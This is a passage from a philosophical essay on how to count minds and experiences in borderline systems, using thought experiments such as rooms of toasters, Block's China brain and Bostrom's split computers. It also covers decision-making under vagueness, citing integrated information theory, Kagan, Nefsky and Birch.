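Pruss (2004), in *Functionalism and the Number of Minds*, argues that functionalism gives the wrong count. In his example, two identical rooms, far apart, each contain 1,000 toasters that together run the same mind through exactly the same history. Intuitively there are two minds. But we can also treat each toaster and its counterpart in the other room as a single part. These 1,000 pairs send signals to one another in the same pattern as the toasters in each room. Pruss counts a pair as broken if its two members ever differ,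 but they never do. The pairs therefore form a third system with the right pattern, and a functionalist seems to have to count three minds.

A functionalist might say that a mind can't contain another mind, so the system of pairs can't have one. Pruss replies by imagining a tiny person who replaces a tiny part of someone's brain and reliably does its job. By functionalist standards, the brain's owner still has a mind, which now contains the tiny person's mind. If the functionalist instead disqualifies the smaller minds because they belong to a larger one, then neither room has a mind and only the system of pairs does.

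An obvious objection is that the two rooms are unconnected, so they don't form one system. Pruss answers by connecting them at their inputs and outputs, so that these are always the same for both rooms. He thinks this doesn't create a third mind, just as two people with linked eyes and muscles would still be two people.

A functionalist can also support the complaint by noting that if one toaster behaved differently, the others in its room would react, while those in the other room would carry on as before. The pairs look like units only because the rooms happen to agree. Pruss defines any disagreement as a breakdown, and defends this by noting that a computer could signal its failure just by printing a message to ignore its output. But if the person describing a system may choose what counts as a breakdown, the number of minds depends partly on that choice. Functionalists who want to count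 minds therefore need to say which descriptions of a system are allowed, in addition to requiring "the right pattern of causes and effects".

### When the units are people

In his 1978 paper "Troubles with Functionalism", Ned Block imagines a system whose units already have minds. The government of China gives a billion people two-way radios and simple instructions for when to send which signal, and together they control an artificial body. For an hour, the population has the same functional organisation as a single human mind. Functionalism implies that the population then has a mind of its own, in addition to its members' billion minds. Block strongly doubts that the population as a whole would feel anything.

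One objection is that an observer the size of a molecule, watching brain cells exchange chemicals, would see no sign of a mind either. Block replies that people have an independent reason to believe that brains produce experience, since they have brains and they have experiences. Nobody has a similar reason to believe that the population of China would produce experience. This is a fair reply to someone who claims that the population would be conscious, but it doesn't show that the population wouldn't be.

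Hilary Putnam had earlier suggested that nothing that feels pain has parts that can feel pain themselves, a rule that would exclude the case. Block answered with a story about tiny aliens whose spacecraft behave exactly like elementary particles. Someone who ate and breathed matter made of these spacecraft for long enough would eventually be made of it. It is hard to believe that this person would stop having experiences merely because the aliens inside them have experiences too.

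Schwitzgebel's 2015 paper "If Materialism Is True, the United States Is Probably Conscious" applies similar reasoning to a group that already exists. Here materialism is the broader view that minds are wholly physical. Materialists generally think rabbits are conscious, and that intelligent aliens would be too, even with very different bodies. Some aliens might have brains made of separate parts that communicate by light. If being scattered doesn't rule out consciousness, and an animal can be conscious without being very clever, it is hard to exclude the United States. Its hundreds of millions of people exchange enormous amounts of information. As a group, they keep track of their numbers and resources, respond to threats, and pursue goals over many years.

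Schwitzgebel answers the objection that a country isn't organised like a brain by arguing that requiring human organisation would be as parochial as requiring human cells. He adds that the United States has the features materialists usually mention, such as complex information processing and flexible responses to the environment. How well this reply works depends on how specific the correct theory of consciousness is. If experiments showed that experience requires one particular arrangement of parts, and the United States lacked it, materialists could exclude the country without prejudice. At present they have only general features and several competing theories, so Schwitzgebel's argument has considerable force.

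### The collection with the highest integration

Integrated information theory replaces these judgements with a calculation. Its measure, Φ (phi), is roughly the amount by which a system's influence on its own past and future states exceeds the influence its parts would have separately. To find Φ, one considers every way of cutting the system in two and uses the cut that makes the least difference. If some cut makes no difference, Φ is zero. Under the theory, a collection of units is conscious only if no overlapping collection has a higher Φ. This rule expresses Tononi's postulate that the same mechanisms can't support several experiences at once.

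Under this rule, the voting toasters have no mind as a group, because they send signals to the counter but it sends none back. A randomly linked room has a Φ of zero if even one toaster has no links, because separating that toaster from the others changes nothing. Any mind in the room would belong to a smaller, well-connected group.

Adding one more toaster can have very different effects. Suppose a room of 1,000 toasters has a mind, and someone connects another by a single weak wire. The weakest cut through the enlarged collection now severs only that wire, so the enlarged collection's Φ is low. The original 1,000 toasters still have the highest Φ, so they keep their mind.

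Suppose two rooms each have a Φ of 10, and we gradually add toasters that link them. When the Φ of the two rooms together reaches 9.9, there are still two minds. If one more linking toaster raises it to 10.1, the combined collection becomes a single mind and the two smaller minds cease to exist, even though almost nothing inside either room has changed. Unplugging that toaster would bring them back. Likewise, if a country's integration ever rose above that of its citizens' brains, the country would become conscious and the citizens would no longer have any experiences of their own.

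Schwitzgebel and Nelson object to these sharp lines. The theory always yields a whole number of conscious subjects, but a tiny difference in structure can change that number by any amount. Ties are also possible. If all 1,000 toasters are interchangeable, every collection of 999 has the same Φ. If that value is higher than the Φ of the whole room, the rule doesn't determine which of the 1,000 collections has the mind.

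### Large, simple circuits

Aaronson's objection, that a large enough simple circuit would be more conscious than a person, depends on how Φ grows with the size of the circuit. An XOR gate detects whether its two inputs differ, as four of the NAND toasters did together. In a large network of XOR gates, Φ can grow in proportion to the number of gates if they form an *expander graph*, a network that has few links per gate but can't be split into two large parts without cutting many links.

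Tononi accepted the conclusion and added that an ordinary flat grid of XOR gates would be conscious as well. How fast Φ grows depends heavily on the arrangement. The last column of this table ignores constant factors.

| Arrangement of the gates | How Φ grows with n gates | Rough size at a million gates |
|---|---|---|
| A single line | Hardly at all | A small constant |
| A square grid | As √n | 1,000 |
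| An expander graph | As n | 1,000,000 |

Adding gates to a line therefore never produces much of a mind, however many there are, while adding them to a grid does.

Tononi defends the result by comparing it to the discovery that the Earth goes round the Sun, which also went against common sense. Aaronson answers that a definition has to fit the clear cases before anyone can trust it on the strange ones, just as people would throw away a new thermometer if it showed that boiling water is colder than ice. He is surer that "you and I are conscious while my toaster is not" than of any of Tononi's postulates.

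Tononi also offers evidence from the brain. The cerebellum has about 69 billion neurons and the cerebral cortex only about 16 billion, but removing the cerebellum hardly affects a person's consciousness. Tononi's theory can explain this, because the modules of the cerebellum have few connections with one another. Aaronson replies that the cerebellum might have a separate consciousness that the rest of the brain has no access to. Tononi can't dismiss that idea as absurd, as most people would, because he rejected the same appeal to absurdity in the case of the grid.

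Aaronson seems right about this. Patients without a cerebellum can report that they still have experiences, which is good evidence about where the reporting person's mind is, but not about how many other minds there were. Tononi's remaining argument is that looking at a blank wall is a rich experience of points and distances, and that a grid in the brain must produce that structure. Aaronson points out that looking at a rope is also an experience of ordered points, yet Tononi denies that gates in a line are conscious.

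### Splitting a computer lengthways

One can also divide a system that already has a mind, instead of adding toasters, and ask when the second mind appears. *Quantity of experience* (Bostrom 2006) begins with two brains in identical states and asks whether they have two experiences or share one. Bostrom argues that they have two, because otherwise copying a brain in severe pain would add no pain to the world. If the universe is infinite, every possible brain state probably occurs somewhere, so if identical brains shared one experience, nobody could cause additional pain. Arguing from ethics to the nature of experience is unusual, but few people would give up the belief that they can cause pain in order to avoid his conclusion.

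Bostrom then assumes that a computer with the right program would have experiences, and describes how to split one. An imaginary plane runs along the middle of every wire, parallel to the current. Engineers insert a thin sheet of insulation along this plane, then move the two halves apart. Imagining the plane changes nothing, and neither does separating the halves once they are insulated, so the second mind must appear when the sheet goes in. No current crossed the plane before then, but if something had blocked the upper half of a wire, the current would have flowed around it through the lower half. The sheet removes that possibility, and each half of the computer can now respond to different inputs in its own way.

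The result halfway through depends on how the engineers insert the sheet. If they insulate one component at a time, the first duplicated gate is too simple to have an experience, but once the duplicated stretch is large enough, part of the experience exists twice. That part grows as the work continues, but there are two complete copies of it at each stage.

Alternatively, they could put a very thin sheet through the whole machine and slowly thicken it, so that the chance of a signal crossing at any point falls from 1 to 0. This affects every part of the experience equally. Bostrom thinks it would be arbitrary for the second copy to appear at one exact thickness, so he concludes that it appears by degrees. There could then be, for instance, 1.78 experiences of exactly the same kind.

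Bostrom reaches the same conclusion about a single computer with unreliable parts. If each gate gives the right output 99% of the time, a run of 1,000 gate operations will go perfectly about once in 23,000 attempts. During that lucky run the machine passes through the same states as a reliable computer, but it isn't obvious whether it has run the program or only imitated it by chance. It has clearly run the program if its gates are nearly perfect, and clearly hasn't if they act at random. Bostrom thinks the quantity of experience falls gradually as the gates become less reliable, perhaps to 0.85 of a mind, while the experience feels the same throughout.

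This offers another reply to Chalmers's argument about Joe, whose neurons are gradually replaced by chips. The red uniforms could look as bright to Joe as ever while the quantity of his experience fell, so he wouldn't be mistaken about how they look.

It is hard to understand what a smaller quantity of the same experience would be. Bostrom says that a fall from 1 unit of pain to 0.3 means less pain in the same sense that one sufferer means less pain than two. But going from two sufferers to one spares somebody, whereas going from one sufferer to 0.3 of a sufferer spares nobody and leaves the pain feeling exactly as it did. Bostrom also considers the alternative that it is indeterminate whether the program ran, and suggests that fractions could make the ordinary concept of a mind more precise.

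His fractions depend on the assumption that a computer has to be reliable to run a program at all. Someone who thinks only the actual sequence of states matters will say the lucky run produced one complete experience. But they will struggle with the split wires, because the actual currents are the same before and after the sheet goes in.

### A button that doubles a mind

*The "Slicing Problem" for Computational Theories of Consciousness* (Gómez-Emilsson and Percy, 2022) describes a machine that would make the split quick and reversible. It computes with water, using a stream in a pipe to stand for 1 and an empty pipe for 0. In an AND gate, two streams collide and fall into the output pipe, while a single stream flows past it and drains away. Pressing a button slides thin sheets into every pipe and gate along the direction of flow. Each half of the machine then carries its own water and performs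 the same computation as before. A second press withdraws the sheets.

If every running copy of the right computation has its own experience, the button creates a second conscious being, and further slicing creates more, without adding any water. If identical computations share a single experience, pressing the button changes nothing, but the difficulty returns when the halves begin to differ. A second mind might appear with the smallest difference or only after the differences pass some threshold, and in both cases a trivial change creates a whole mind. If the second mind appears gradually, then for a time it is unclear where one mind ends and the other begins.

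The view that identical computations share an experience also has an odd consequence for ethics. Suppose three people are suffering in slightly different ways. If we adjusted their brains until all three ran exactly the same computation, then on this view there would be one sufferer instead of three, even though all three bodies would still show signs of suffering.

Gómez-Emilsson and Percy direct the argument at theories on which the right computation is enough for consciousness in any material, and they suggest that theories requiring a particular physical process may avoid it. The argument also applies to integrated information theory, because each half of the sliced machine can have the same Φ as the original. Gómez-Emilsson and Percy accept that a theorist could embrace the consequences. The button also doubles the number of working calculators without adding water, since the two halves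 can now do different sums, and nobody finds that mysterious. The case is troubling only for people who expect the amount of experience to track the amount of matter, or who think that inserting a sheet of plastic shouldn't be enough to make a mind.

### Brains that split by thickness

Yudkowsky asked the same question in *The Conscious Sorites Paradox* (2008) about the Ebborians, an imaginary species with brains like flat sheets of conducting polymer. They reproduce when the sheet splits into two thinner layers. There is one brain at the start and two at the end, but the layers stop influencing each other gradually, and Yudkowsky asks when one Ebborian becomes two.

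Yudkowsky was defending an interpretation of quantum mechanics in which the world branches, with a version of each observer in every branch. Critics complained that it gives no exact moment at which one observer becomes two. He replied that the same difficulty would arise for the Ebborians even without quantum mechanics, so it isn't a special problem for his interpretation. He wanted to say that there is no exact moment, but felt he couldn't, because his confidence that the world will stay orderly seemed to him to depend on more observers seeing order than chaos, which requires counting them.

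If we identify experience with a brain process and find that the process has no definite boundary, we may conclude that there is no definite fact about the experience. A reader objected that this is backwards, because the existence of one's own experience is definite and we would be giving up something certain to protect a theory about what it is. Someone who accepts this objection has a reason to look for a physical basis of experience with boundaries as definite as experience itself.

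The objection is persuasive about whether there is any experience, but less so about how many subjects are having it. An Ebborian partway through splitting can be certain that something is being felt without being certain that exactly one subject is feeling it. A commenter in a later discussion of the essay suggested that a half-split Ebborian might be 1.5 people, since nothing guarantees that people come in whole numbers.

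### Between one subject and two

Schwitzgebel and Nelson defend a careful version of that suggestion. They define a conscious subject as a bundle of experiences that occur together. Someone who tastes a cake, feels the warmth of tea and remembers a childhood town, all as parts of one overall experience, is one subject. Two experiences that don't occur together in this way belong to two subjects, even if they occur in the same body.

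Roelofs imagines a doubtful case in which two separate brains are joined one connection at a time until there is a single unified subject. If there are two subjects at the start and one at the end, either a single connection turns two subjects into one or there are stages with no definite whole number of subjects. People who insist on whole numbers have to claim that no method of joining any two brains could pass through such a stage. Schwitzgebel and Nelson point out that this is a bold claim about every possible case, and that it needs more support than the fact that we normally find whole numbers of people.

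Counting minds is already puzzling in some real cases. The arms of an octopus work partly independently of its head. The Hogan twins, whose skulls are joined and whose brains overlap, have different personalities but can report each other's sensations. A hypothetical AI system consists of a computer in orbit and 200 robots on a planet, each with its own processors. If the links between them are rich enough, the whole system is plausibly one subject, and if they are sparse, there may be 201 subjects. For a system halfway between, an answer of "101" would be misleading because it suggests something like a crowd of 101 people.

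Schwitzgebel and Nelson describe one way this could happen. Suppose two brains share a little tissue. Each has a million experiences of its own, and they share only the faint sound of a distant motor. These are plausibly two subjects. Now suppose they share a million experiences and differ only in that one sees a green dot and the other sees a red dot. This looks more like one subject with a slight split. As the brains slowly fuse, the first situation becomes the second, and at some point in between, neither "one" nor "two" seems like the right number of subjects.

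People cannot imagine feeling two things neither together nor apart. Schwitzgebel and Nelson reject the demand to imagine this, for the same reason that Schwitzgebel rejected the demand to imagine a borderline experience. They add that a creature with a divided mind might be able to imagine it, by imagining in a divided way.

They conclude that the number of subjects could be indeterminate or could fall between whole numbers, and they don't choose between these. Indeterminacy seems easier to defend, because it isn't clear what would make something 0.8 of a subject rather than 0.7. The argument assumes that consciousness depends on complex processes that can themselves be partial or overlap. Someone who believes in indivisible souls can reject the argument, and so can a supporter of integrated information theory who is willing to accept the sharp lines.

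Their definition also applies to the room of 1,000 toasters, where it counts subjects by bundles of experiences rather than by collections of parts. If the 1,001 overlapping collections share one bundle, the room has one subject, even though any one of the collections would have been enough to produce it. If no two things can share an experience, as Kim's theory implies, each collection has its own bundle and there are 1,001 subjects. People who agree about every toaster and wire could still disagree about how many subjects there are.

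## How to judge a collection near the boundary

The owner of a room of 500 toasters may have to act before philosophers agree about vagueness or consciousness. The owner may need to know whether to trust the room's answers, or whether letting its wires overheat would cause pain, and asking whether the room is smart is a poor way to find out either.

### Scores in place of a verdict

To decide whether to trust a room, the owner can replace "smart" with a list of capacities and test each one separately. The results form a *capacity profile*. Suppose a room of 400 toasters solves 90% of arithmetic problems and recognises 40% of faces, while a room of 600 solves 60% and recognises 80%. A user can then choose the smaller room for arithmetic and the larger one for recognising faces, without deciding which is smarter.

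The profile should also include how the owner measured each score. An all-or-nothing pass mark can make steady improvement look like a jump, so it helps to give the underlying scores. Two rooms of the same size can perform very differently, so it also helps to test several. Separate tests can reveal damage that one good score would hide. For example, after OLMo-7B lost two weights, its multiple-choice score alone would not have shown the damage to its other abilities.

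Combining a profile into one number brings back an arbitrary choice, because someone has to weight the capacities. If arithmetic and faces count equally, the larger room leads 70 to 65. If arithmetic makes up 70% of the total, the smaller room leads 75 to 66. A total is useful only to someone whose purpose justifies the weights.

### Counting neurons

A simpler shortcut is to count the units. People who want to help animals sometimes do this when they estimate *moral weight*, which is roughly how much an animal's interests should count compared with those of other animals or people. Shriver lists some advantages of using neuron counts in *What Neuron Counts Can and Can't Tell Us about Moral Weight*. Researchers can in principle count neurons, and the count correlates to some extent with cognitive abilities that may matter morally. Using neuron counts is also better than ignoring animals altogether.

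But these advantages don't show that a brain with twice as many neurons has twice the moral weight. *Why Neuron Counts Shouldn’t Be Used as Proxies for Moral Weight*, a summary of Shriver's report for the research organisation Rethink Priorities, finds no straightforward evidence that differences in neuron counts reliably predict the capacities that matter for welfare, and no compelling conceptual argument that they do. The cerebellum, for example, has most of the brain's neurons, but people stay conscious without it. The problem is even plainer with toasters, since by count alone a million unconnected toasters in a warehouse would outweigh a working room of a thousand.

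The count can also be uncertain. *Neuron count-based measures may currently underweight suffering in farmed fish* warns that current estimates for farmed fish are unreliable and recommends counting the neurons directly. Rethink Priorities suggests combining neuron counts with other measures, including whether a species has capacities relevant to welfare. This seems sensible, although anyone who combines them has to choose how much weight to give each, as the owner of the two rooms did.

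### What research could settle

It is harder to tell whether the room feels pain, and the owner should first ask what kind of doubt this is. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls a borderline case *relative* if we only lack the means to answer the question, and *absolute* if the question itself is incomplete. A borderline heap is an absolute case, because no research could establish the minimum number of grains in a heap.

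Consciousness seems different from baldness. Chin (2015) points out in *Borderline consciousness, phenomenal consciousness, and artificial consciousness* that nobody expects science to discover how few hairs a person can have without being bald, but people do expect it to discover whether octopuses are conscious. Chin calls octopuses, fish, frogs, late-stage human foetuses and some patients in a vegetative state borderline conscious, meaning that they are neither definitely conscious nor definitely not conscious. This leaves open whether there is a fact about their consciousness that nobody has found yet.

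There may be no answer in borderline cases. Chin thinks researchers who study clearly conscious creatures will find that more than one natural kind (a grouping that reflects the structure of the world) fits them. Suppose all these creatures share a pattern of brain activity and a type of cell that produces it. An octopus might have the pattern without the cells. Studying more people wouldn't show whether "conscious" refers to the pattern or the cells, because people have both.

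Chin proposes that different groups of scientists stipulate which kind they mean, according to the evidence and their research interests. He argues that biologists already do this legitimately with the word "species". Chin quotes Chalmers, who says of the experience of mice and viruses, "These are not matters for stipulation". Chin's proposal could help scientists compare their results, but it is less helpful to a cook who wants to know whether boiling a live octopus will hurt it.

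A good test of any doubt is to ask what evidence would remove it. If nobody can describe such evidence, the case is more likely to be indeterminate, though the hidden boundary that epistemicists propose would be just as hard to find.

### Putting numbers on both kinds of doubt

Suppose the owner believes that small rooms feel no pain, large ones do, and a borderline zone lies in between. The owner isn't sure where the zone is, and has a *credence*, or degree of confidence, in each of three possibilities.

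| Borderline zone | Credence | What this implies about a room of 500 |
|---|---|---|
| 50 to 100 toasters | 0.2 | It clearly feels pain |
| 400 to 600 toasters | 0.5 | It is a borderline case |
| 5,000 to 10,000 toasters | 0.3 | It clearly feels no pain |

The credences measure the owner's ignorance and add up to 1. The middle row also involves indeterminacy, because if it is correct, no fact settles whether the room feels pain. To turn the table into a single probability of pain, the owner has to decide how to count a borderline case. Counting it as no pain gives 0.2, counting it as half a case of pain gives 0.2 + 0.25 = 0.45, and counting it as pain gives 0.7.

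How the owner counts the borderline case may not affect the decision. Suppose a cooling system would prevent the pain, if there is any, and preventing it would be worth 100 units of money to the owner. The expected benefit is 20, 45 or 70 units, depending on the method. The method therefore affects the decision only if the system's price is between 20 and 70. The system is worth buying at 10 and not worth buying at 80, whichever method the owner uses.

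Research can make the choice of method more important. If the owner learns that the zone isn't at 5,000 to 10,000, the credence that the room clearly feels pain rises to 0.29 and the credence that it is borderline rises to 0.71, so the possible answers run from 0.29 to 1. If the owner learns that the zone is definitely at 400 to 600, they run from 0 to 1, because the answer then depends entirely on how to treat a borderline case.

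### Choosing when no fact decides

Counting a borderline case as half treats indeterminacy like uncertainty about a coin flip. The philosopher Stephen Schiffer thinks the two call for different attitudes. According to Wright (2006), in *Vagueness-Related Partial Belief and the Constitution of Borderline Cases*, Schiffer starts from the observation that people typically half-believe claims about borderline cases. Schiffer (2003), in *The things we mean*, distinguishes this vagueness-related partial belief from the standard kind and argues that only the standard kind must obey the rules of probability.

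The difference appears when someone combines two claims. If two independent coins each have a one-half probability of landing heads, the probability that both do is one quarter. But if someone is half inclined to call a room smart and, for unrelated reasons, half inclined to call it large, there is no obvious reason for them to be only a quarter inclined to call it "smart and large". The room is a middling case of each, so it also seems a middling case of both together. If Schiffer is right, the figure of 0.45 is the sum of two quantities that follow different rules.

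In *Decision-Making Under Indeterminacy*, Williams (2014) asks how a person should act on such a belief. In his main example, a selfish man called Alpha is about to enter a machine, and someone called Omega will come out. It will be indeterminate whether Omega is Alpha. Alpha can spend his money on a party now or invest it so that Omega becomes rich.

| Choice | Value to Alpha if he is Omega | Value to Alpha if he is not Omega |
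|---|---|---|
| Invest | +100 | −100 |
| Hold the party | +10 | −90 |

If the machine gave Alpha an ordinary 50% chance of survival, investing would have an expected value of 0 and the party −40, so he should invest. When his survival is indeterminate, he has the same four values but no probabilities to weight them by.

Williams gives a person a separate set of beliefs for each sharpening, one of the exact meanings that supervaluationists consider. For the room of 500, suppose that on half the acceptable sharpenings of "feels pain", a room in the middle of the zone feels pain. The owner's credence in pain is 0.7 on those sharpenings and 0.2 on the others. No sharpening gives 0.45, so Williams's method doesn't allow the compromise. If the cooling system costs 30, the owner should buy it on half the sharpenings but not on the rest. A rule called Caprice permits either choice. Williams prefers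 a stricter rule, Randomize, under which the owner should choose at random, with a 50% chance of buying.

Williams sketches an argument by elimination that this is the right way to act, but he doesn't claim to have proved it. Always treating indeterminate survival as death would make it no different from death, and the same problem arises if it is always treated as survival. He thinks a fixed price at which Alpha changes his mind fits best with degrees of truth, so a degree theorist can still defend the figure of 0.45. Someone who accepts Bostrom's fractional quantities of experience can also defend it, if a borderline room feels half as much pain.

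Choosing at random can also lose the owner money over time. The owner might buy the cooling system for 30 on Monday, guided by one sharpening, and sell it for 25 on Tuesday, guided by another on which it is worth only 20. The owner would then be 5 poorer and have no cooling system, which is worse on every sharpening than never having bought it. Williams considers having the owner keep track of past choices so that later ones don't conflict with them, or make an arbitrary judgement about the room and then act on it. *Time-Slice Epistemology and Action Under Indeterminacy* objects to his theory and proposes alternatives, while defending the view that no basic rule of rationality connects what a person thinks at different times.

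Choosing at random is harder to accept when the room's pain is at stake than when Alpha risks his own future. Two owners with identical rooms and identical evidence could end up treating them differently for no reason. A careful owner could state the range from 0.2 to 0.7, say which method produced the final choice, and explain why. For example, someone who thinks causing pain is much worse than wasting money has a moral reason to count borderline cases as pain, even though no fact about the room requires it.

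### Switching off one toaster

Suppose the owner of a working room of 1,000 toasters wants to switch one off to save electricity. If the capacity has a sharp cut-off that is equally likely to be at any of the 1,000 steps down to an empty room, switching off one toaster has a 1 in 1,000 chance of destroying the whole capacity. If every toaster instead supports an equal share of the capacity, switching one off certainly destroys a thousandth of it. The expected loss in both cases is a thousandth of the capacity's value.

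*Nefsky on Tiny Chances and Tiny Differences* (2020) discusses the philosopher Julia Nefsky's doubts about this kind of reasoning. She points out that a single person usually has either a tiny chance of making a difference or a chance of making only a tiny difference. But small chances of loss still lead to losses. If 1,000 owners of rooms with hidden cut-offs each switch off one toaster, on average one room loses everything.

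Kagan (2011), in *Do I Make a Difference?*, uses the same arithmetic to defend *consequentialism*, the view that whether an act is right depends on its results. The view is challenged by cases like buying one chicken, which seems to make no difference to how many chickens farms raise. Kagan imagines a butcher who orders another 25 chickens whenever customers have bought 25. A customer who doesn't know the day's sales has a 1 in 25 chance of causing 25 more chickens to suffer, so the expected effect is one chicken's suffering. Kagan calls examples like this *triggering cases*. The expected effect is the same with other numbers, such as a 1 in 100 chance of affecting 100 chickens.

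A customer's place in the queue doesn't matter either. If customers buy exactly 50 chickens, the butcher would have ordered fewer if any one of them had stayed away, so all 50 made a difference. If they buy 67, none of them did, including the person who bought the fiftieth. Likewise, every voting toaster in a majority of one was pivotal.

The calculation fails when the person knows more about how close the cut-off is. If a customer somehow learns that exactly 66 other people will buy chickens that day, their own purchase will have no effect, and Kagan accepts that consequentialists then have no objection to it on these grounds. If the owner knows that the room's cut-off is between 600 and 400 toasters, switching off the first of 1,000 cannot destroy the capacity. Going from 600 to 599 has a 1 in 200 chance of destroying it, five times the average of 1 in 1,000.

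The odds can also change as the owner removes toasters. If the owner has removed 500 and the capacity is still there, a hidden cut-off must be among the remaining 500 steps, so the next removal has a 1 in 500 chance of destroying the capacity. In the room where each toaster contributes an equal share, the next removal still destroys a thousandth of the original capacity. An owner who can't tell whether the room still feels anything can't update the odds this way.

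Budolfson (2018), in *The inefficacy objection to consequentialism*, argues that people often know enough about their situation to make the expected effect of an act much smaller than the average effect. *Consequentialism and Collective Action*, by Hedden, discusses Budolfson's example of a man who prints 20,000 T-shirts a month and always sells between 14,000 and 16,000. He would print 25,000 if he sold more than 18,000, but one more customer has almost no chance of pushing sales that high. Hedden replies that spare stock usually moves the thresholds further apart, so crossing one has a larger effect, and that people still don't know where the thresholds are. Hedden seems right about chickens, since few customers know their butcher's figures. But the owner of a room with a well-tested reserve is more like a customer who knows those figures.

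Even when the expected losses are equal, the owner may care how the loss is spread. A thousandth less accuracy may not bother anybody, but a small risk of total failure would worry a hospital that relied on the room. Equal expected losses are equally bad only if each additional increment of capacity is worth the same.

### When nobody can feel the difference

Kagan's argument works only if at least one step in a series makes a difference, and some series seem to have no such step. He adapts an example from the philosopher Derek Parfit, in which 1,000 people each control one switch on a torture machine. The victim feels nothing when all the switches are off and terrible pain when they are all on. But each switch adds so little current that the victim can't tell whether it is on. If only felt pain matters, each torturer can claim to have done no harm.

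Kagan replies that such a series is impossible. If asked "are you in pain?" at each setting, the victim would say "no" at the start and "yes" at the end, so the answer must change somewhere. The answers are immediate reports of how the victim feels, so Kagan concludes that at least one switch changes the feeling. The change could be very slight. The victim might, for example, report mild discomfort 11 times out of 100 instead of 10, or notice the change only by comparing each setting with having no current.

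Kagan claims only that some steps must change how things feel. As he notes, this doesn't solve the sorites paradox. A grain of sand can make a visible difference to a pile without turning it into a heap.

Nefsky replied to Kagan in the same journal in 2011, arguing that he had dismissed these sorites-like cases too quickly. There is good reason to agree with her, because the victim, like the person walking past the toaster rooms, has to switch answers somewhere, and the switch could reflect how the victim applies the word "pain" rather than a difference between two feelings.

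She also considered that some other factor might have made the pain worse without the last increase in voltage. *Apparent Vagueness and Graded Harms* (2013), a blog post defending consequentialism, replies that an earlier increase must then have been responsible. That nearly assumes what is in dispute, but the post could make a weaker claim. If a random fluctuation in the current might set off the pain at any of a hundred settings, each switch could slightly raise the chance of pain, which would be enough for an expected harm.

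Gunnemyr (2024), in *Making a vague difference*, thinks Nefsky found serious flaws in Kagan's argument without showing that its conclusion was wrong. He argues that epistemicism, supervaluationism and three-valued logic all imply that these cases have a threshold. But crossing it may make no perceptible difference, and if only perceptible differences matter, crossing it then does no harm.

Hedden offers another argument for thresholds. If each outcome in a series were exactly as good as the one before it, the last would be exactly as good as the first, so in a series that goes from good to terrible, some neighbouring outcomes can't be equally good. However, two outcomes might be *on a par*, meaning that neither is better but they aren't exactly equal. A series could then get much worse even though no single step makes it worse. Hedden accepts that this defeats the claim that every such case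 has a trigger, but he thinks a plausible theory of choice still lets consequentialists condemn most of the acts in question.

Indeterminacy raises a similar problem for the owner of 1,000 toasters. Suppose there are 1,000 acceptable sharpenings, each with its cut-off at a different step. Any particular removal is harmless on 999 of them, but removing every toaster destroys the capacity on all of them. Someone who treats the sharpenings as equally likely can calculate an expected loss of a thousandth for each removal. Williams's rules don't allow that averaging, so the owner needs a way to judge the whole series of removals and not only the next one.

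Parfit took a different approach, suggesting that an act that does no harm by itself can be wrong because it belongs to a set of acts that together harm someone. Nefsky objects in *Fairness, Participation and the Real Problem of Collective Harm* that a torturer whose switch makes no difference can deny belonging to the harmful set. This objection is weaker when one owner removes all the toasters, because nobody else could be responsible for the result.

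### Precautions without a verdict

The philosopher Jonathan Birch proposes a way to make policy without settling which creatures have experiences. In *The Edge of Sentience* (2024), he calls a system a *sentience candidate* if the evidence shows a realistic possibility that it has experiences that feel good or bad, and it would be irresponsible to ignore that possibility. The evidence must also be detailed enough for people to identify threats to the system's welfare and design precautions. Birch counts octopuses, crabs and insects as candidates. He thinks precautions should be proportionate to the risk, and that panels of ordinary citizens, informed by experts, should judge what is proportionate.

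A room of 500 toasters might meet the first condition but not the second. A credence of 0.2 that it clearly feels pain is too high to ignore, but the owner also needs some idea of what hurts it. If the room gives up other goals to cool itself when it overheats, that would be some evidence that overheating hurts it. Birch warns that such evidence is less reliable for language models, because training on human writing lets them imitate the behaviour people treat as signs of feeling.

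"Realistic possibility" is itself vague, so someone could remove toasters one at a time from a candidate collection and ask when it stops being a candidate. This problem is less serious than the same one about pain, because people assign candidate status for a purpose, so they can choose a boundary and move it when they learn more.

A stronger objection is that the category discards information. A system with a 20% chance of feeling pain and one with a 90% chance could both be candidates, but if their pains would be equally bad, the expected harm of ignoring the second is far greater. Birch can answer that the citizens' panel should consider this when deciding what is proportionate. But the panel then needs at least rough probabilities and some view on how to count borderline cases. The cooling system that costs 10 is worth buying however the panel counts such cases.
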